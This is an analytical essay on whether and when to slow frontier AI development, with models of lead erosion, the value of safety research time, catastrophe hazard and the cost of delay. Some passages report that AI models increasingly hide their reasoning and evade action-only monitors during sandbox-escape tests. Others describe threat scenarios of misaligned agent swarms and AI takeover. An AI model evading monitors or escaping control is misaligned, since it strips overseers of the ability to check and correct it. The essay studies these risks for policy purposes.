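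The most important objection for safety is that if a country uses up its lead early, it has less of it left when AI becomes most dangerous. Its developers would then be under the most pressure to skip tests when skipping them could do the most harm, so the early slowdown might have made the world less safe.

In Gan's simple model, how much a slowdown reduces the leader's margin at the dangerous stage depends on how soon that stage comes. Suppose the leader halts for just under four months, loses half of its six-month lead and returns to full speed. It recovers a third of the loss after three months and about 80% after a year, because a follower that is closer behind has less to copy. Slowing down a year before the dangerous stage would therefore reduce the margin only a little, while slowing down three months before would reduce it substantially. If the follower relies mainly on its own research,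 the leader recovers more slowly or not at all.

Some advocates of pacing think the United States has plenty of room to slow down. Parrack argues that its real advantage is compute, which would let American companies match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. They could also do twice as much research as China and increase their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. That may be true of modest requirements, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a halt or a tenfold cut in research compute.

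Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not delay a developer at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and more careful development might have avoided some of them. One company's experience is weak evidence for this, but if accidents would have stopped a company anyway, a slowdown delays it by less than the slowdown's full length.

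### When the follower slows down too

Chinese companies would have less to distill and copy if American companies slowed down, so they would slow down somewhat too, even if they didn't want to. If they get most of their progress by distilling and copying, American companies could slow down together and keep much of their lead. *America First* makes this argument, acknowledges that it is speculative, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. That measurement would narrow the range of catch-up times more than anything else here, because it would replace Gan's fitted 81% with a measured figure.

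China might also choose to slow down. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if your competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush, rushing is better for you too, since you prefer both the lower risk and the world in which you win. But if the risk is only 10% when neither side rushes, then rushing against a competitor that holds back adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. It is stable for both sides to rush and also for both to hold back, so which one happens depends partly on what each side expects the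 other to do.

An American slowdown could change those expectations. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow because it also wants AI development to be safe, and thinks experience with domestic rules would help with a later agreement. But the American example would work only if both governments believe the risk is high. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doubts the risk may race whatever the others do, in which case American restraint would help it gain ground.

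### Companies in the same country

The same limit applies between companies, where leads can be smaller. If a rule halts only the leading American company for six months, and the second company is two months behind, the American frontier is delayed by about two months, or somewhat more if the second company had been copying the first. After that, the rule mainly puts the second company in front. A rule that binds every American company avoids this, but the delay is then limited by how far behind foreign rivals are.

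*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that get through the takeoff in 18 months. If they could agree on one research share that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. When only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Adding more companies makes each of them race harder.

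Companies in the model race for two reasons. The first to finish has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a company that speeds up bears only part of the extra risk it creates. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These shares are not evidence about real companies' motives, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to put half of their compute into capabilities research, which gives the 18-month takeoff.

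The estimate of 69 months also leaves out foreign rivals. To go that slowly, the companies would put only 0.06% of their compute into capabilities research, and in Gan's follower model a foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months. Even if American companies coordinated perfectly, they could therefore use only part of the delay they would choose without foreign competition.

So far, the companies have agreed to much less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop AI, so the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

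Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants to do with others. Anthropic, which he leads, has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Limits on the rate of progress would come later, and companies in democratic countries would adopt them together. He says some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A common limit could help the leading company keep its position, which gives competitors a reason to distrust that company's proposal.

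Companies would have less reason to race if they all published their capabilities research immediately. In Gan's idealized case, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But foreign developers could read the same papers and catch up sooner, which would leave American companies less time to slow down. The AI Futures Project therefore asks companies to publish only their safety research under domestic rules, though it notes that the case for secrecy is weaker if Chinese companies would steal the capabilities research anyway.

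## What alignment research gains from extra time

A company that gains six months still has to use them to make its AI safer. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, depends on researchers' time, compute for safety experiments, access to capable models, and AI labor. Slowdown measures affect these inputs differently, so delays of the same length can help by very different amounts.

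### What a month contains

Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and 100 units of compute. It spends 40 units on customers, 55 on capabilities research and 5 on safety, of which 4 go to experiments and 1 to running AI agents. These starting numbers are invented. The table compares a month under a chip ban that halves the developer's compute, under the AI Futures Project's compute shares (with 25% for safety), and under a full pause on training stronger models.

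| Input to safety research | No measure | Chip ban | Research-compute cap | Training pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 50 | 50 | 50, plus any who switch from capabilities | 50, plus any who switch from capabilities |
| Compute for experiments | 4 | 2 | 20 | 4 to 48 |
| Compute for AI agents | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Best model to study and use | Improves at full speed | Improves more slowly | Improves much more slowly | Stays the same |

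A chip ban could leave safety researchers worse off. If it halved their compute from 5 units to 2.5 and stretched a 12-month stage of development to 15 months, they would have a quarter more time. But their total compute for the stage would fall from 60 unit-months to 37.5. Unless the company protected its safety budget, the stage would have to last more than 24 months for their total compute to increase. When a ban restricts only a foreign follower, as American export controls do, the leader's safety researchers gain nothing until their company uses its longer lead to slow down.

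A cap on research compute with a safety minimum does much better. If it doubled the length of the same stage, safety compute would rise tenfold, to 600 unit-months (24 × 25).

A training pause frees 55 units, but the company doesn't have to spend any of them on safety. A strict pause that banned all training would also stop some safety experiments. For example, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests removing every known way to cheat from old training environments, then training a model on them to see whether the cheating disappears. Carlsmith thinks restraint is difficult partly because it has to leave room for the research it is supposed to allow time for.

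AI labor is the input that has changed fastest. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarizes a November letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister. According to the letter, each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work (agent-days) per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. If safety researchers use agents that much, the team of 50 gets nearly 300 agent-days per working day, compared with 25 in January. An agent-day is probably worth less than a day of human work, since agents finish only about half of the multi-hour research tasks without help.

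### The case for late months

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

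Mo Bavarian, a longtime capabilities researcher at OpenAI whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says he changed his mind for a similar reason. A few years ago, he considered alignment work premature because much of it would probably prove useless for the systems that eventually mattered. *The Checklist*, an older essay on what success at AI safety would involve, argues that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. That dependence is a reason to value months gained late in AI development, but it also gives every safety-minded company a reason to keep racing.

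Researchers also get more help from AI in later months. Anthropic says AI now leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to ai-monitor. If that help extends to safety, a month of delay in 2027 could produce much more safety research than a month in 2025 would have.

How much more a late month is worth than an early one depends on the work that people still have to do. Suppose a study takes four months, three for coding and experiments and one for people to check and interpret the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the study takes 1.3 months, about a third of the original time. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the month of checking, so a late month could never be worth more than four early ones. Companies could also have AI do the checking, but only if they already trusted it.

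AI also speeds up capabilities research, perhaps more than safety research. If it makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, a stage that used to last 12 months lasts 3. In that time, safety researchers do what used to take them six months, so the stage contains half as much safety work as before, even though they get twice as much done each month.

### The case for early months

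Some safety work has to be done in sequence. Researchers might find a fault in one model, develop a fix, and then wait for the next model to see whether the fix still works. If each round takes two months, five rounds take ten months, whether the team has 50 people or 500. A six-month slowdown just before the dangerous stage allows only three rounds. Mowshowitz thinks that much alignment work has long lead times like this, and that starting early was always valuable.

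Institutions also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that Congress can take several years to act, and that the government's first steps on AI were at least a year behind the technology. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, would use slower development partly to build up independent auditors and give them plenty of practice. Auditors can't get that practice in the last few weeks before a dangerous model arrives.

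But rules can also come too early. In the same essay, Amodei argues that detailed AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have risked missing the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policies. He says that requirements that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the effort of complying with a fixed list. Time gained early therefore seems better used for training auditors and developing tests than for settling the details of a law.

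The other argument for acting early is that a slowdown planned for later may never happen. Mowshowitz expects that without preparation, people will probably either wait too long to slow down at all or do it clumsily with whatever tools are at hand. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicts that once AI research is fully automated, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will happen at least every 24 hours. That forecast is extreme, but even at a tenth of that speed, a government waiting for the most useful moment to slow down could easily miss it.

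### Weighting months by usefulness

The critical window, where preparation does the most good, has no sharp edges. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero treats it as a continuum in which work becomes more valuable as the dangerous capability approaches, and proposes judging slowdowns by "leverage-weighted time". This means multiplying the months at each stage by their usefulness and adding the results:

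useful months = *w*₁ × *m*₁ + *w*₂ × *m*₂ + …

Here *m* is the number of months spent at a stage and *w* is the value of each month. Suppose a month in the window is worth 1 and a month before it is worth 0.2. Without slowdown measures, there would be 12 months before the window and 6 in it.

| Measure | Months before the window | Months in the window | Useful months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
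| None | 12 | 6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Six-month pause before the window | 18 | 6 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| The same pause, with a rebound that shortens the window by two months | 18 | 4 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| Gradual slowdown across both stages | 14 | 10 | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| Six-month pause in the window | 12 | 12 | 14.4 | 6.0 |

The pause in the window looks best if it happens. If the chance of that is *p*, its expected gain is 6*p*, which beats the early pause without a rebound when *p* is above 20%. But if early months are worth 0.8, because so much of the work is sequential, the early pause gains 4.8 useful months, and the late one is better only when *p* is above 80%. The choice therefore depends on the weight given to early months and the probability that the late pause happens, both of which are judgments. The weights could also change the ranking of the AI Futures Project's two main rules, since they add most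 of their delay at different stages.

Extra months at the same capability level also become less useful over time. Calero expects that people would eventually learn most of what they could from one generation of models and need slightly stronger ones to continue. If each month of a pause is 10% less useful than the month before, a six-month pause provides 4.7 times the benefit of its first month, and a two-year pause provides 9.2 times. The two-year pause is four times as long but provides less than twice the benefit, which favors a slow rise in capabilities over a long freeze.

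### Whether more time produces more safety

So far, few researchers have been available to use extra time for alignment. Mowshowitz quotes Shavit's estimate that about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on the alignment and control problems that matter most for self-improving AI. A one-month delay would give those 20 people 20 extra person-months. Reassigning 80 of their colleagues would add 80 person-months every month, as much as the original team would gain from a four-month delay. The newcomers would need time to learn and couldn't speed up steps that must happen in sequence, but reassigning them requires no law or agreement with China.

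The value of extra time also depends on what researchers work on. Shavit complains that the usual approach is to fix whatever cheating was most common in the latest training run. This makes the next product usable while the underlying problem grows. A company could spend a six-month delay this way and learn little about systems more capable than the ones it already has.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's modeling, such a pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland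 thinks this is a slight underestimate. Six weeks of preparation for one model can apparently delay overall progress very little, so estimates have to count the time a safety team gets separately from the milestone delay.

Anthropic will also try not using a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. The commitment doesn't cover safety research, so safety teams could have better AI help than capabilities teams for those two weeks. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

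Whether AI can use such periods well depends partly on its research taste, its ability to choose worthwhile experiments. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure this, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount of compute.

Suppose a future model could choose safety experiments well enough to learn as much as human researchers do with half the compute. The 4 units of experiment compute in the first example would then be equivalent to 8, and late months would be worth more. However, capabilities teams could use the same model, and a model that chooses experiments well in other AI research might still choose poorly in safety research.

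Anthropic tested models' judgment about safety research directly, with a benchmark called TASTE. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model must pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

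A reader of *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* objected that the human raters could discuss and revise their scores, while the models couldn't. The reply confirmed that the humans agreed no more often than chance before these discussions, so the comparison may be unfair to the models. But experts have trouble agreeing on which safety research is worth doing, and that is a bigger problem for estimating the value of an extra month.

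Monitoring AI models has become harder as they have improved. Developers often use one model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, AISI warned that this oversight would probably erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

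Safety methods can therefore lose value as models improve. Suppose researchers develop a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts, but six months later it catches only 60% of a stronger model's attempts. They will spend some of the next six months restoring the monitor's performance. The seven months between AISI's warning and its results produced a better understanding of the problem, but the problem also got worse. Time gained by holding capabilities back is more valuable than time in which they keep advancing, because existing methods keep working for longer.

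### A year or two, many years or none

Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. By that estimate, one more year would at least double the time available. He thinks the year would be productive because today's models are worth studying and developers have plenty to learn from them. He doesn't estimate how fast alignment research reduces risk.

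In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland disagrees. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and he doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should be spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day waiting period almost not worth commenting on. Even over six more generations of Claude, the number Häggström supposes, the waiting periods would delay new models by a total of only 12 weeks.

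Short delays can still be valuable even if alignment might take ten years. One more year of research wouldn't finish a ten-year problem, but few people can be certain it will take that long, and a year matters a great deal if it might take only two. Short delays can also help secure longer ones. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

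The opposite objection is that careful companies can manage without much extra time. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well "with even moderate prudence". His view supports going at full speed less than the quote suggests, since he signed the August letter on pacing AI and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Others object more strongly because they expect so little further progress that losing control isn't a serious possibility. If they are right, delay mostly postpones benefits.

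Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. AISI's results support that doubt, at least for monitoring. They don't show that alignment as a whole is getting worse, because a model can be hard to monitor and still behave well.

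### Measuring safety progress

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The available figures measure inputs, such as researchers and agent-days, or particular abilities, such as catching a misbehaving model. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so weak that disputes over whether to block a given model are unavoidable. Researchers also can't yet use it to estimate how much six weeks of alignment work would reduce risk.

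A usable measure of alignment progress would have to hold capability constant. Suppose a company's old model sabotages 4% of test tasks, and its stronger successor, trained with newer safety methods, sabotages 5%. If the successor would have sabotaged 8% with the old methods, the new ones prevented three-eighths of the failures, even though the sabotage rate rose from one model to the next.

In January, Anthropic could measure what its alignment research had gained since November by training pairs of smaller models, one with its November methods and one with its January methods. Outside evaluators could then give both models the same tests, which neither the company's researchers nor its models had seen. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of staff and compute would show which inputs had mattered. Testing the methods on later, stronger models would show how quickly they lose their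 value.

Estimating how much those results reduce risk would be harder. Preventing three-eighths of test failures might cut the chance of catastrophe by three-eighths, or by almost nothing if the remaining failures are the dangerous ones. Evaluators would need to know which failures lead to serious harm outside the tests, and there has been no AI catastrophe to check their answers against. Any formula that links safety knowledge to risk therefore depends partly on judgment.

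## How delay changes the risk of catastrophe

Gan links safety research to risk with a formula borrowed from the economics of environmental disasters. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

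A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

State hazard is the risk from having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates over time because every month gives the model new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how much capability developers add, not how long they take. Slowing down therefore increases total state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

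Suppose a full-speed takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, split equally between state hazard and step hazard, and nobody learns anything about safety along the way. At half speed, state hazard doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, while step hazard stays at 0.69. The total hazard rises to 2.08, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%. Safety research would have to remove a third of that total to offset the extra months.

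### A year of safety research

Gan's formula includes that research as a stock of safety knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer that spends its usual 5% of compute on safety adds 0.086 to S each month, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

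Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder, continues its safety research, and then follows its original path. Its knowledge rises by 12 × 0.086 = 1.03, which multiplies later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the risk falls from 75% to 39%. Use of the existing model during the pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the risk to 40%.

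The next table varies how productive safety research is and holds the full-speed risk at 75%.

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard that remains after 12 months | Risk of catastrophe | Risk including the pause itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 76% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 60% | 56% | 57% |
| Gan's figure (0.086 a month) | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Double | 13% | 16% | 17% |

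Gan chose 0.086 to reproduce the 40% risk in an AI Futures Project example, so using the model to confirm that figure would be circular. The AI Futures Project supposed "for the sake of example" that full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of AI takeover and that regulation could reduce this to around 40%. Under the regulation it had in mind, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. Gan translated this into a 12-month pause during which compute doesn't grow.

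The two judgments are also consistent with more than one formula for how risk falls with delay. If risk fell in a straight line from 75% to 40% over the year, it would be about 57% after six months, the same as in Gan's model. After two years, it would be 5%, compared with 18% in Gan's model. The choice of formula hardly affects estimates for the delays that domestic rules might achieve, but it matters a lot for the longer delays that an international agreement might achieve.

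### When another month lowers the risk

An extra month of safety research protects all later development, but it also adds a month of danger from the model already in use. In Gan's model, the month lowers the risk if

m × A > w

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. The table shows the result at four points in an 18-month takeoff.

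| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Hazard removed by a month of research (*m* × *A*) | Hazard of waiting a month (*w*) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The net reduction in risk from waiting falls to zero just before month 16. By then, the model in use is dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. That point would come at month 16.7 if the company moved its capabilities compute into safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it used all its compute to serve customers and learned only from the models it runs.

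This favors early pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks late months are worth more because smarter AIs can help with the research. Gan tests that possibility for a 12-month pause in which capabilities compute goes to safety. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, the best start is month 2, but waiting until then barely helps. Waiting clearly helps only if both are true. The best start is then month 9, which reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning. Without any pause, the risk is 48 percentage points higher than with the best-timed one.

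These calculations assume that the developer resumes at its old pace. If it instead uses all the chips that accumulated during the pause, it advances faster than before, which can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard from waiting but removes 0.201 because the developer later gets through the most dangerous capability levels faster. The risk falls by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points because the model in use during the pause is much more dangerous by then.

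I put little weight on the first of these results, because it assumes that a capability gain is equally dangerous however fast it happens. Gan acknowledges that the rebound could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, which is what people who worry about overhang mostly expect.

### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

For the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, for example 1% a month for each company. It calls this "enormously high" in one sense, since US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. Three companies that each had a 1% risk every month for 30 months would together have a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe.

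A government worried about China would want a deadline as well as a risk ceiling, so that no capability arrives more than a year late. *Risk Ceilings* examines whether the government can promise both without knowing how productive safety research is. The scenario's ceiling is a total hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Developers would need 4.05 units of safety knowledge (ln 57) to bring it down to the ceiling. Because returns diminish, putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast as usual. They can therefore gain at most about 0.236 units a month, so they need at least 17.2 months. A full-speed takeoff takes 18 months and the deadline allows another year, so they have 30 months.

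If safety research is less productive than Gan assumed, the minimum rises. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can satisfy both promises. Even above 57%, a rule might fail, because the calculation doesn't account for the compute needed to develop the AI.

Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice. Under this policy, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year. After that, following its original development path takes only an eighth of its compute, and it keeps the rest on safety. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Gan can't say whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

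Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The share is small because compute keeps growing, so most of the value comes near the end of that period. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at the minimum productivity and 2% at the assumed level.

A government that was sure of the assumed level could choose a version that reduces customers' losses, with 7.5 months of safety research first and 39% of compute for customers afterwards. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value in the first two years, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be worth money to customers even if the research itself stayed the same.

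The two promises become harder to keep if early lessons don't transfer to stronger models. If half of the knowledge doesn't transfer, the learn-first policy needs slightly more than the assumed productivity. The government would also need a way to measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging estimates from several outside assessors, but considers existing third-party assessments lacking and notes that one by METR contains no numerical risk estimates. It also expects companies to press assessors for favorable estimates.

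### Fixed compute shares

Auditors can check compute shares without estimating any hazard. With fixed shares, the success of safety research also affects only the risk, not the dates of AI milestones. Under a ceiling, the first effect of weak safety research is delay. The next table compares Gan's simulated ceiling with a rule that gives 7.7% of compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety. Full-speed risk is 75% in every row.

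| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Risk under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's figure | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

When safety research is weak, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than at full speed, because the developer spends years just below the permitted hazard. But the comparison is somewhat biased against ceilings, because the simulated company spends only 5% of its compute on safety until it hits the ceiling, more than a year into the takeoff, while the fixed shares require 25% from the start. A company that did more safety research before reaching the ceiling would do far better.

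The result also depends on whether weak safety research means that full-speed development carries more than a 75% risk of catastrophe. If it does, the ceiling looks better. With research half as productive, the ceiling then lowers the risk from 94% to 88%, but it takes almost 33 months of delay and so misses the deadline. Fixed shares, too, can raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, they add about 5 percentage points to the 75%, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models.

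None of these figures account for foreign rivals. When there are rivals abroad, a rule that makes the leader safer can increase the overall risk to the world.

### What forecasters expect from a longer delay

Other estimates of how much a slowdown would reduce risk rely on individual judgment. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the project's Plan A goes ahead. In that plan, described in the project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with ten years and strong international cooperation, and 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort.

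Neither figure is an estimate of what a ten-year delay alone would achieve, because Plan A also requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research and lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo said of alignment, "I'm not even sure a decade would be enough", and thought it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research.

Gan's formula gives a much lower risk than Kokotajlo's 15%. With knowledge growing by 0.086 a month, a ten-year pause at the start of takeoff would leave a risk of about 3%, nearly all of it from the hazard of waiting. If the risk fell from 75% to only 15% in ten years, including that hazard, knowledge would be growing by about 0.025 a month, less than a third of Gan's rate. This could be because progress slows once researchers have made the easier discoveries, or because some of the risk doesn't shrink with research. Kokotajlo thinks Plan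 A would most likely fail because regulators wrongly approved a dangerous AI, probably early on, and worries next about the agreement breaking down.

Forecasters disagree even more about the risk without any delay. *Risk Ceilings* cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. With Gan's productivity, the same 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 25% to 10%, or from 5% to 2%. Those are reductions of 15 and 3 percentage points, compared with 35 for someone who starts at 75%.

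Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that such figures aren't strictly comparable, because people differ in what they count as doom, over what period and under what conditions. Samotsvety's estimate runs to 2100, for example, while the AI Futures Project's covers a takeoff of 18 months. Even "takeover" is hard to date, and the AI Futures Project considers thresholds ranging from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off a data center to the deaths of more than a billion people. We therefore learn very little about the effect of a slowdown by comparing one person's estimate of the risk with a slowdown to another person's estimate without one. Two estimates from the same person are more informative, though they are still opinions.

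*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than either the amount of relevant safety effort or the "safety tax" that developers can bear. Kokotajlo's example of such a tax is an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much compute. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would have ten times as much in 20 months, while one whose compute had stopped growing would remain ten times slower if it used the method.

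The AI Futures Project has also run about ten role-playing exercises that start from something like Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, roughly two went wrong in a similar way. The players restricted compute without requiring transparency, few people could work with the AIs, and alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. A game can't show how likely this sequence is, but it is plausible. Judged only by months of delay, the slowdown would have looked like a success until its last year.

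### What waiting costs

For people alive today, the strongest argument against delay is that many of them will die waiting for superintelligence. Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If aligned superintelligence could cure aging and most diseases, a high risk of catastrophe might be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

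We can add this cost to Gan's condition. Someone alive today benefits from aligned AI only if there is no catastrophe and they live long enough to see it. An extra month raises the first chance and lowers the second, so for them it is worth having if

m × A − w > c

where *c* is the monthly chance of missing out because of the wait. About 5 million people die every month, or 0.06% of the world's population, so *c* is at least 0.0006 if AI would have saved all of them.

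At the start of takeoff in Gan's scenario, the left side is 0.117, nearly 200 times as large. The month of delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 28%. For a population of 8.2 billion, that saves about 250 million lives in expectation, compared with 5 million deaths. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the month would remain worthwhile for any full-speed risk above about 0.7%. If the full-speed risk is 75%, the month would remain worthwhile as long as safety research were at least about 2.5% as productive as Gan assumes.

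Each further month of delay reduces the risk by less, because less risk remains to remove. Eventually the monthly reduction falls to *c*, and people alive today would be better off if development went ahead. The table shows how long it takes to reach that point when a pause begins at the start of takeoff. A pause also adds risk from other dangers that advanced AI would have ended, such as a pandemic or nuclear war that destroys civilization.

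| Chance of other catastrophes that AI would have prevented | Best length of pause at Gan's productivity | Best length at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 27 years |
| 1% a year | 4 years | 18 years |
| 10% a year | 2.4 years | About 3 months |

The longest pauses are unrealistic because they assume that no rival catches up and that researchers never run out of things to learn from the same models. But in every case except the last, the best pause is longer than the year or so that the United States could probably take alone. Deaths from ordinary causes are therefore a reason not to pause for decades, but only a weak reason not to pause for that year. That reason is weaker still for people who also count future generations, because a few years' delay would do those generations little harm compared with a catastrophe that could destroy their entire future.

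Bostrom's preference for a late, short pause is compatible with this if early safety research is nearly useless. Gan cites Bostrom's work for the possibility that stronger models make safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, that added productivity favors a later pause only if early lessons also lose much of their value. Bostrom also lists overhang as one way a pause can backfire.

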